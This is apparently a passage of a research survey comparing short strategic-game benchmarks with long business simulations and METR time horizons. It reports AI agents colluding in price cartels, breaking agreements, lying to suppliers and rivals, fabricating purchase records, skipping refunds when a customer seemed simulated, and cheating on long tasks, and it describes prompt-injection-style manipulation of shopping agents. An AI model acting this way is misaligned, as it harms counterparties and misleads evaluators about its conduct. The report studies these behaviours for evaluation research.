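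An agent loses little by taking the first acceptable offer if the later ones are no better. With the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a random choice among suitable businesses, so they must have compared some prices unless the search had already removed the expensive options. But a restaurant that always answered first and noticed that the agent took first offers could raise its price a little with each order. An agent that accepted any first offer with positive utility would end up paying almost $40 for the $20 dinner. The real agents might refuse long before that, since they know the usual price, but the experiment did not test how far a fast seller could raise its price.

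The researchers tested dishonest sellers by adding manipulative text to some business descriptions. They used false claims of credentials or popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and text that imitated instructions to the shopping agent. They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business.

| Shopping agent | Effect of the manipulative text |
|---|---|
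| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small, with averages usually below 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small, except for an average of 1.6 with the strongest false instructions in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | False instructions often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | As for GPT-4o, and false credentials and popularity also worked well |
| Qwen3-14B | Unclear, because it rarely completed a payment at all |

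Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best but was among the models most biased toward the first proposal. A short test of gullibility would therefore miss this bias, which a different seller could exploit. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues describe their markets as static, because no participant had to learn from earlier deals. Static markets probably make the models look safer than they would be in a long run. Suppose a new manipulation has a 5% chance of working on an agent, and a seller tries a different one in each deal. If the attempts are independent, the seller has a 92% chance of finding one that works within 50 deals, and can then reuse it. An agent that remembers the failed attempts could stop dealing with that seller.

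### Vending machines at the same location

Most long business simulations keep the other side fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that StockBench replays real share prices, which the agent's trades never move, and that CoffeeBench tests one model at a time against the same reference agents. Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the vending machine test, lets the models respond to each other. Andon Labs places the models' machines at the same location for a simulated year. The agents can trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own. Vending Times, a trade magazine, reports that they e-mail one another under pseudonyms.

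An agent can no longer keep one price, because a rival next door can undercut it the next day. The agent can respond by lowering its price, changing its products or e-mailing the rival to propose that both charge more. The table shows such proposals across the 2026 model generations. The first case is from Futurism, and the others are from Andon Labs posts, including *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The counts of broken agreements are from Vending Times.

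| Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and rivals | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 made every first proposal, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games; Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

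Conduct has varied from model to model, with no steady improvement or decline. When Opus 4.8 came out in May, Andon Labs found that it joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and found no cases of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Some of that behaviour returned with Fable 5 two weeks later. In one game, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could control the competitor's prices.

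Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in its five arena games, but five games are too few to establish much. Andon Labs therefore ran 24 more business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12, and Opus 4.8 in four of its 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose coordination, but it also tried to coordinate more than twice as often per e-mail.

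The counts of broken agreements are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made. An agent that breaks 11 of 40 agreements is more reliable than one that breaks both of the two it made. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Vending Times also reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that is the same as its solo leaderboard average, so it doesn't show who won in the arena.

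For the September models, Andon Labs published results from both versions.

| | Solo, average of six runs | Arena, average of four games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three models earned less with rivals nearby, as expected when rivals share customers and cut prices. Opus 5.5's smaller drop in earnings might mean that it handles competition well, or just that it earned less without rivals to begin with, and four games are too few to tell which.

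### When breaking an agreement pays

Consider two hypothetical machines whose owners have agreed on a price. Each earns $60 a day while both keep to it. If one undercuts, it earns $90 a day until the other notices and matches the lower price, after which both earn $40 a day for the rest of the year. With n days left and a rival that takes r days to react, the agent that undercuts earns more if

90r + 40(n − r) > 60n, which simplifies to n < 2.5r

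If a rival reacts after one day, breaking the agreement is profitable only in the last two days, but if the rival takes 30 days, it is profitable as soon as fewer than 75 days remain. The formula applies only if the rival doesn't break the agreement first. Since both sides know when the year ends, a careful rival might undercut before the agent does.

A slow reaction is plausible, since the agents in Civilization VI rarely checked on their rivals. An agent that doesn't check gives its rivals a reason to cheat, but it loses out only if the game lasts long enough for them to notice. In a single-round game rivals can't retaliate, so undercutting is always advantageous and the score can't be used to distinguish a patient agent from one that ignores the future.

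Price fixing is illegal in most countries, but the same calculation applies to legal promises, such as a contract to supply a rival with goods.

### Skill and unpunished misconduct

Vending-Bench scores models only on their final bank balance, so money earned by cheating counts as much as money earned by negotiating well. The models cheated without Andon Labs prompting them to. According to a summary of Petersson's talk (AI Engineer, 2026), an ordinary profit goal can make unacceptable strategies attractive, much as tax fraud leaves a person with more money if nobody catches them.

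Some ways of raising the balance, such as finding a cheap wholesaler, keeping popular products in stock and noticing a rival's price cut, would be just as useful under strict enforcement. Other gains depend on the lack of enforcement. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

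Two kinds of behaviour are harder to classify as skill or dishonesty. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid a supplier by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its purchase history. Bluffing about how much one is willing to pay is normal in negotiation, but inventing records is deception, and a real supplier might ask for the invoices. Breaking a price agreement is also ambiguous, because it betrays the rival but gives customers lower prices, so a count of broken agreements measures neither dishonesty nor skill.

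Agents do not seem to need misconduct to win. GPT-6 Astra led the solo leaderboard and never lied. In an earlier arena, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refunded every customer with a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and still finished behind both rivals. However, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and came second only to Astra.

These comparisons can't show how much any one model gains by cheating, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5 in the solo test, but that test has no rivals to collude with.

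A better test would run the same model with and without enforcement. The simulator could fine cartels with some probability, let suppliers verify a quoted price and reduce sales at machines that refuse refunds. The money an agent still earned under enforcement would be a better measure of its business skill. Its behaviour would probably change too. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model decides what to refuse based more on how easily others could detect the behaviour than on how much harm it does.

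The models also take into account that their counterparties may not be real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was part of a simulation. Suspicion can also make an agent too cautious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' findings about Claude Fable 5.2, which finished 12th in the solo test. It recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a complaint as an exam question. It haggled weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. Its suspicion had some basis, since the published rules do mention dishonest suppliers. But its low score may be weak evidence of how it would treat suppliers it believed were real.

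### Ten champions in twenty seasons

Wang and colleagues also put their 15 models in one football league, with the careful script running the sixteenth club. A player who signs for one club is no longer available to the others, and clubs that want the same player submit sealed bids.

Success tended to last against the scripted rivals of the solo version. The four highest-scoring solo runs each held the title without a break through year 20. On the seed with published standings, 13 of the 15 models led their own league at year 10. In the shared league, ten different models won the title, and the champion retained it in only two of 19 season changes. Claude Fable 5 got the best final score, 76.3, with only four titles, and Muse Spark 1.1 came second with 62.5.

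The paper attributes the contrast to adaptation, since live rivals can bid talent away from whoever leads. That may be right, but equal strength would produce the same pattern without any adaptation. Thirteen models lasted all 20 years. If 13 equally good clubs drew lots for the title each season, there would be 10.4 different champions on average over 20 seasons, and the reigning champion would win again about 1.5 times. The real league was very close to both figures. A league of 16 equally competent scripts would show how much the title rotates without adaptation.

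The bidding is better evidence that the models responded to their surroundings. Claude Fable 5 made 91 transfer offers in the shared league, compared with about ten in a solo run. It ended with a net worth of 507 million credits, compared with 1,742 million on the solo seed with published figures. The two worlds differ, but the gap in net worth is large enough to suggest that competition kept the model's early advantages from compounding.

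Unlike other early leaders that collapsed late, Gemini 3 Flash was already doing badly at year 5. It led the league table, but its club had a net worth of −6 million credits, and its score of 12.7 ranked it 13th of the 15 models. It also finished 13th, after two late firings, so its year-5 score was a better guide to its final rank than its league position. It took 2,642 actions in all, twice as many as the winner, including 452 transfer offers, and at each crisis its notebook entries shifted to short-term fixes.

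The same holds for the whole field. Calculated from the published standings, the rank correlation between year 5 and the final order is 0.45 for league position and 0.69 for score. On the solo seed, the correlation for score was only 0.19. So live rivals did not make early scores less informative here. They may have exposed weak managers sooner, since scores at year 5 ranged from 2.1 to 47.4 in the shared league but only from 18.6 to 35.8 in the solo runs.

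Much of the 0.69 comes from three weak models that ranked in the bottom three at both points. Without them, the figure falls to 0.39, which could easily be due to chance with 12 models. Wang and colleagues also ran only one shared league and advise treating differences of a few points as ties.

### What live opponents in short games leave out

Short games can also contain opponents that adapt. Cattle Trade rewards an agent for noticing that a rival bluffs. The poker matches in Game Arena give an opponent as many chances to learn as the supplier in the pricing example had, because each session has 100 hands and the models see a full record of earlier hands.

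But these games lack most of what makes adaptation costly in business:

- **Reputation.** A supplier that has heard about an agent's broken promises can ask for payment in advance or refuse to deal. In an arena, the next game starts without any record of the last one, and the opponents have to play.
- **Retaliation.** Game Arena's chip resets keep poker players from weakening each other for later hands. A price war can reduce a company's income for months and leave it unable to restock.
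- **Time to learn.** In Cattle Trade the agents have 50 to 60 turns, split among three opponents, to find a habit and use it. The agent may also have changed its behaviour by then.

Live opponents may also be poor learners. The football managers still misjudged sellers' limits after hundreds of refused bids, so an agent that survives against such models may still be easy to exploit. This weakens the evidence from both Vending-Bench Arena and card games.

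A short test could measure exploitability more directly. The tester would give a strong model the records of an agent's earlier negotiations, let it play 20 more deals against that agent, and compare its profit with that of an identical model without the records. The difference would be a minimum estimate, because a cleverer opponent might exploit the agent further. Twenty deals could be enough, since in the pricing example four deals with a supplier that remembered earlier ones reversed the ranking of the two agents. The test would still use only one opponent, whereas human customers can tell one another what works. Customers of a real shop run by an agent talked it into losses.

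## How far short-game and long-run rankings agree

The most direct test would be to correlate the same models' scores on short strategic games with their scores on long runs. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published such a study. Researchers have compared short games with each other and long runs with each other, so comparing the two types means combining leaderboards that different groups built for different purposes.

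### The nearest studies

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that invents two-player card games with betting. The researchers picked 50 games that differed as much as possible, and twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the models remembered nothing from earlier matches.

The resulting ranking predicted play in unfamiliar games very well. Its rank correlation was 0.96 with results on ten newly generated games and 0.95 with the pooled results of six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Changing the scoring rule affected the ranking more than changing the games did. When the researchers ranked the models by matches won instead of chips won, the new order had a correlation of only 0.77 with the original. They leave agentic tasks and play over several deals to future work.

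*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares game scores with 20 established benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but not with results from long runs. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) argues that rankings based on aggregate scores don't carry over to new settings, and cites competitions where rankings changed between the public and hidden tests.

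Another approach is to test the same models on longer tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* reports results for GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in a simulated physical environment. As the tasks got longer, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet started slightly ahead at 96% but fell behind, to 26%, 11% and 4%.

The two models' order reversed, but the evidence for a real reversal is weak. The percentages are consistent with 27 attempts per setting, in which case Claude's early lead would be a single success. GPT-5 mini's largest lead, 11 successes to 7, could easily be chance. The short tasks were too easy to separate the two models.

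### What the leaderboards have in common

The short arenas and the long simulations share few models. Müller and Müller chose inexpensive models for Cattle Trade, and Game Arena used models that were leading in February 2026, while the long tests mostly feature later flagships. The *TextArena* paper, from 2025, predates nearly all of those flagships. No model from Cattle Trade or Game Arena ranks in the current top ten on Vending-Bench 2. Only two models from either arena were also tested on FM-Bench, which simulates managing a football club.

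| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle Trade, skill rating | 30.1 | 21.8 |
| Chess in Game Arena, Elo | 1297 | 122 |
| Football, scripted rivals | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| Football, live rivals | 15.8 | 0.8 |

All four tests put Gemini 3 Flash far ahead. But two rankings of only two models agree half the time by chance, and their correlation can only be 1 or −1. The test conditions also differed. Müller and Müller ran the models at low reasoning effort with at most 4,096 tokens per response. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used each provider's default settings and no tools, while Wang and colleagues used the full recommended reasoning and 26 tools. Both short tests used a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, which may differ from the version in FM-Bench.

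Gemini 3 Flash's results also show how much a rank depends on which other models are tested. It came first of seven language models in Cattle Trade, second of eleven at chess and sixth of ten at poker. In the long simulations, it came fifth of twelve in the start-up by He and colleagues and tenth of 15 in the solo football league, and it went bankrupt in every run of the start-up by Chen and colleagues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the best of seven cheap models can be mediocre among flagships.

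Among newer models, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 in the generated card games (0.72 against 0.45 chips per game above average) and earned nearly three times as much on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equal in the card games (0.64 and 0.63) but finished third and tenth of twelve in He and colleagues' start-up task. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote almost no notes in that task, although the harness deleted all but the last 20 turns. The card games needed no notes, so they could not have exposed this weakness. With three runs per model, the gap in the start-up task may still be partly luck.

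A larger obstacle to prediction is that the chess and poker rankings in Game Arena barely agree. The rank correlation for the ten models that played both is 0.16, calculated from the published results. Luck explains little of this, because each model played many hands of poker. Playing style probably explains some of it. When the opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded its big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2, the poker winner.

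If the rankings from two short games have a correlation of 0.16, the ranking from a long task cannot have a correlation above √((1 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.76, with both. Two such games therefore cannot both be excellent predictors of the same long task.

The long tests don't agree closely with each other either. When models are ranked by their best run, Claude Opus 4.8 came third in Chen and colleagues' start-up test, but it came twelfth at football. Four models from the football test (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5) also appear in the Vending-Bench 2 top ten or in Andon Labs' September results. The rank correlation between their solo football scores and their vending balances is 0.4, and randomly ordering four models gives a correlation at least that high three times in eight.

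### Fifteen models in two football leagues

FM-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because the same 15 models managed a club for 20 simulated years against scripted rivals and then in a league with one another. The rules, tools and harness were the same in both. The table shows each model's rank by final score, excluding the scripted club.

| Model | Scripted rivals | Live rivals | Difference (d) | d² |
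|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 10 | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 8 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
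| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 236, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 236 / (15 × (15² − 1)) = 1 − 1,416/3,360 ≈ 0.58

The usual method for a 95% interval converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 0.66 here. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval for ρ from roughly 0.1 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no agreement to strong agreement. Researchers would need about 56 models to get an interval from 0.40 to 0.75 around a correlation of 0.6.

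Both versions last 20 years, so run length can't explain the changes in rank. The opponents changed, but so did the simulated worlds and the number of runs. The solo ranks come from averages over three worlds, while the shared league ran once, in a fourth, so 0.58 also includes the effects of luck. If the change of opponents alone can move Kimi K2.6 from second to ninth, a five-minute game with different opponents and rules has little chance of predicting the exact order.

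Andon Labs draws a more optimistic conclusion from its September 2026 results, writing that its competitive vending arena "matches the single-player results". GPT-6 Sol won clearly in both versions. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 swapped places, though they finished only $164 apart in the arena. The rank correlation is 0.5, and half of the possible orderings of three models would score at least that high. The claim is fair for the winner, but three models are too few to show whether rankings generally stay the same when models compete.

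### How luck hides agreement

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between models and not from chance. Low reliability weakens every correlation, by an amount known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short test × reliability of long test)

Short games can rank models very reliably. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked their models on random sets of 12 games, the median correlation with the ranking from all 50 games was 0.94. Long tasks are usually repeated far fewer times, and in Civilization VI, final scores varied more between runs of the same model than between models.

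The published football scores allow a rough estimate of reliability. The 15 solo averages, each taken over three worlds, have a variance of 165. A single model's score has an average variance of 93 from world to world, so luck accounts for about 93/3 = 31 of the 165. The remaining 134 reflects lasting differences between models, which gives a reliability of 134/165, or 0.81. With one run per model, the reliability would be 134/(134 + 93), or 0.59.

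If a short game had a reliability of 0.95 and measured exactly the ability that the football league rewards, the true correlation would be 1, but the observed correlation would be √(0.95 × 0.81) = 0.88 with three worlds and 0.75 with one.

Even this is too optimistic for most choices between models, because much of the variation comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 31 points below the next-worst model. Without it, the reliability of the three-world averages falls to 0.45, and the perfect short game would have a correlation of only 0.66. A researcher who found 0.66 might wrongly conclude that the game fails to measure something important.

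Luck could also account for much of the reshuffling between the two football leagues that Wang and colleagues attribute to adaptive rivals. If the models had played the scripted rivals again in a new world, the same formula gives an expected correlation between their new scores and old averages of √(0.81 × 0.59) = 0.69, or about 0.31 without Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between the scripted league and the one with live rivals was 0.58, or 0.49 without that model, which isn't clearly lower. The estimate is rough because the formula applies to scores, not ranks, and counts a world that is hard for everyone as bad luck.

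The same caution applies to the weak correlation between the year-5 football standings and the final order.

### A narrow field at the top

Correlations also shrink when the models have similar ability. If r is the correlation across a wide range of models, and u is the spread of short-game scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrower group is about

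r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation is 0.8 across the whole field and frontier models are half as spread out, the correlation among frontier models alone would be 0.55. The football results show a similar drop. The correlation between the two leagues is 0.58 for all 15 models but only 0.29 for the eight that did best against scripted rivals. With only eight models, chance may explain some of the difference.

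*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the choice of harness, the software around a model, affects performance on long tasks more than the choice among comparable frontier models. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that testing every model in every harness could refute. If the hypothesis is right, improving a short game would do little to improve predictions of performance on long tasks unless the tester also used the harness that the buyer plans to deploy.

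### One ability behind many scores

Luck and a narrow range of models make agreement look weaker than it is, while general capability can make it look stronger. If better models are better at nearly everything, chess ratings will correlate with vending profits even if no chess-specific skill helps an agent run a vending machine.

Good evidence supports such a general factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between different kinds of benchmark as within one kind. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale.

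Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. BALROG, a set of games, has a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Doing well at games thus seems to be part of the same general pattern as doing well at science questions.

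Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested prediction more directly with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service with tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, a correlation of about 0.88. Using three separate factors instead explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods.

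This is the best case for prediction. A company choosing a supplier doesn't need to know why a score forecasts performance. If long strategic runs behaved like Zhu's four benchmarks, a reliable short game could rule out most weak models at little cost. But those benchmarks don't require an agent to deal with the consequences of its decisions over a simulated year, and predictions for each one could draw on the other three.

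Much of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with much newer ones, which almost any test would rank in the same order. Release date accounts for about half the variance in Zhu's main factor (R² = 0.505). Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate when they cover models from a wide range of dates, citing METR's time-horizon data, which runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

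Andon Labs fits a line to Vending-Bench 2 balances by release date, with an R² of 0.95. The fit includes only models that set a record, so the balances in it can only rise. It leaves out weaker new releases such as Claude Fable 5.1.

The cause of the general factor also matters, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate investment, and developers happen to invest in many at once. A second, weaker pattern in the scores somewhat supports the contingent view. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile, and Claude models dominate the first group. In a contingent world, a short game could predict long runs well for years, then stop predicting them once developers began training specifically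 for the game.

### What remains at equal capability

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree among models of equal general capability. With S for the short game, L for the long run and G for general capability, it is

partial correlation = (r_SL − r_SG × r_LG) / √((1 − r_SG²) × (1 − r_LG²))

Suppose scores on a short game and a long run correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with a general index. The partial correlation between the game and the long run, controlling for the index, is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.22. The game would still predict the long run, but the index alone would predict it better, and adding the game to the index would improve the prediction only a little. If the partial correlation stayed near 0.6, the game would be measuring something relevant to the long run that the index misses.

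Shadarevian and colleagues made this check for their six additional games. Holding scores on LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) constant, they found a partial correlation of 0.90 between strength in the original card games and strength in the new ones. The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because the check covered only ten models. LMArena is also an imperfect control, since it measures which chat answers people prefer, and any capability it misses still affects the partial correlation. Still, the result suggests that models have some strategic skill beyond general chat quality, and that this skill carries over from one short game to another. Nobody has measured whether it also carries over to long runs.

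Small samples are an even bigger problem for partial correlations than for ordinary ones. With 15 models, a partial correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.67. Researchers would need roughly 170 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

Matching the work itself could control for ability more precisely than any general index. *Benchmarking the Residual* defines a measure for this purpose:

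horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

In the paper's example, an agent completes each of four software repairs 80% of the time when it starts from a clean state, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A football club or a vending business is harder to divide this way, because year 10 has no single correct starting state.

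A plain correlation between short-game and long-run results would be easier to obtain, because Andon Labs has already run the expensive long simulations. Its Vending-Bench 2 board lists 63 models, and a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If all 63 models were still available and played a common set of short games, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.74. Researchers could then repeat the calculation for models released within a few months of each other, since those are the models a buyer would compare.

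## Whether growth in software time horizons carries over to strategy

Besides comparing models at one moment, as rankings do, we can look for a link by following the best models over time. METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks has grown exponentially since 2019. If that growth reflects a general ability to complete long tasks, agents should also be improving at long strategic work. But the growth may mostly reflect progress in programming, which would make it a poor guide to when an agent can run a business.

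### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the same tasks the models attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and counted 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

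Each model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t = h the right side is zero and p is one half.

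GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope (β) of roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. At that rate, GPT-5 would succeed on 77% of 34-minute tasks, 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 23% of tasks of about nine hours. But its results varied widely even among tasks of similar length. On those between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

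METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects two common misreadings. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an employee who knows the project does in eight hours.

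METR also counts a task as long only if it is coherent work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task. By this rule, a series of poker hands in which chips reset after each hand is a short task repeated, while running a vending business for a year is one long task.

One result from software tasks supports short tests. METR originally gave each model its own slope, β, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single β for all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Curves with the same slope never cross, so under this fit the model that does better on 15-minute tasks also does better on eight-hour ones. The shared slope may predict better partly because separate slopes are hard to estimate, and the data cover several generations of models, whose differences would show up on any test. Still, large reversals between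 short and long software tasks can't be common, or the shared slope would predict badly.

### A work week, doubling in under four months

METR published its newest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. In early 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3.

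The exact time horizon is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Models could complete nearly all the tasks in the suite by then, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are partly estimates of how long a person would need.

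The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times were double their true values, correcting them would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grew with task length could change the doubling time, for instance if the best engineers took on the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

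The 3.6-month estimate doesn't establish that growth has sped up recently. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a pre-update estimate of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days that includes 3.6 months (about 110 days). It also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. METR checks for such cheating, but a high rate makes estimates of long time horizons harder to trust, much as misconduct complicates the vending results.

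### Similar growth, very different levels

In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in other domains. Many of the human times were estimates, so the figures are rough.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
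| Tesla's self-driving | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | – |

Agents that operated a computer through its screen or a browser were about two years behind software agents, but their time horizons grew at a similar rate. This is evidence that the growth rate in software carries over to other kinds of task, and evidence against the length of the horizon carrying over. The time horizon for strategy could double every few months and still be a hundredth as long as the one for software. Growth can also be much slower, as it has been in self-driving.

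Results on video questions are a warning that time horizons may mean little for strategy if longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure means little because METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. METR therefore leaves out a benchmark if β, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, is below 0.25 for more than half the models. The price of a freelance programming job also failed as a measure, since o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues also found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

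Long strategic runs may have the same problem. If most days in a simulated year of running a vending business repeat an easy routine, the year may be more like a long video than a long debugging job.

### Messier work

METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. The benchmarks in the cross-domain study barely cover management, one of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

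The November update adds tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an opponent, but in both, as in business strategy, the agent has no quick way to test whether its idea is good.

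Figures from real work support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks rated at two to four hours. That success rate implies a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, less than a tenth of a work week. Results varied greatly by type of task, with agents succeeding on 79% of checks on training runs but failing on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

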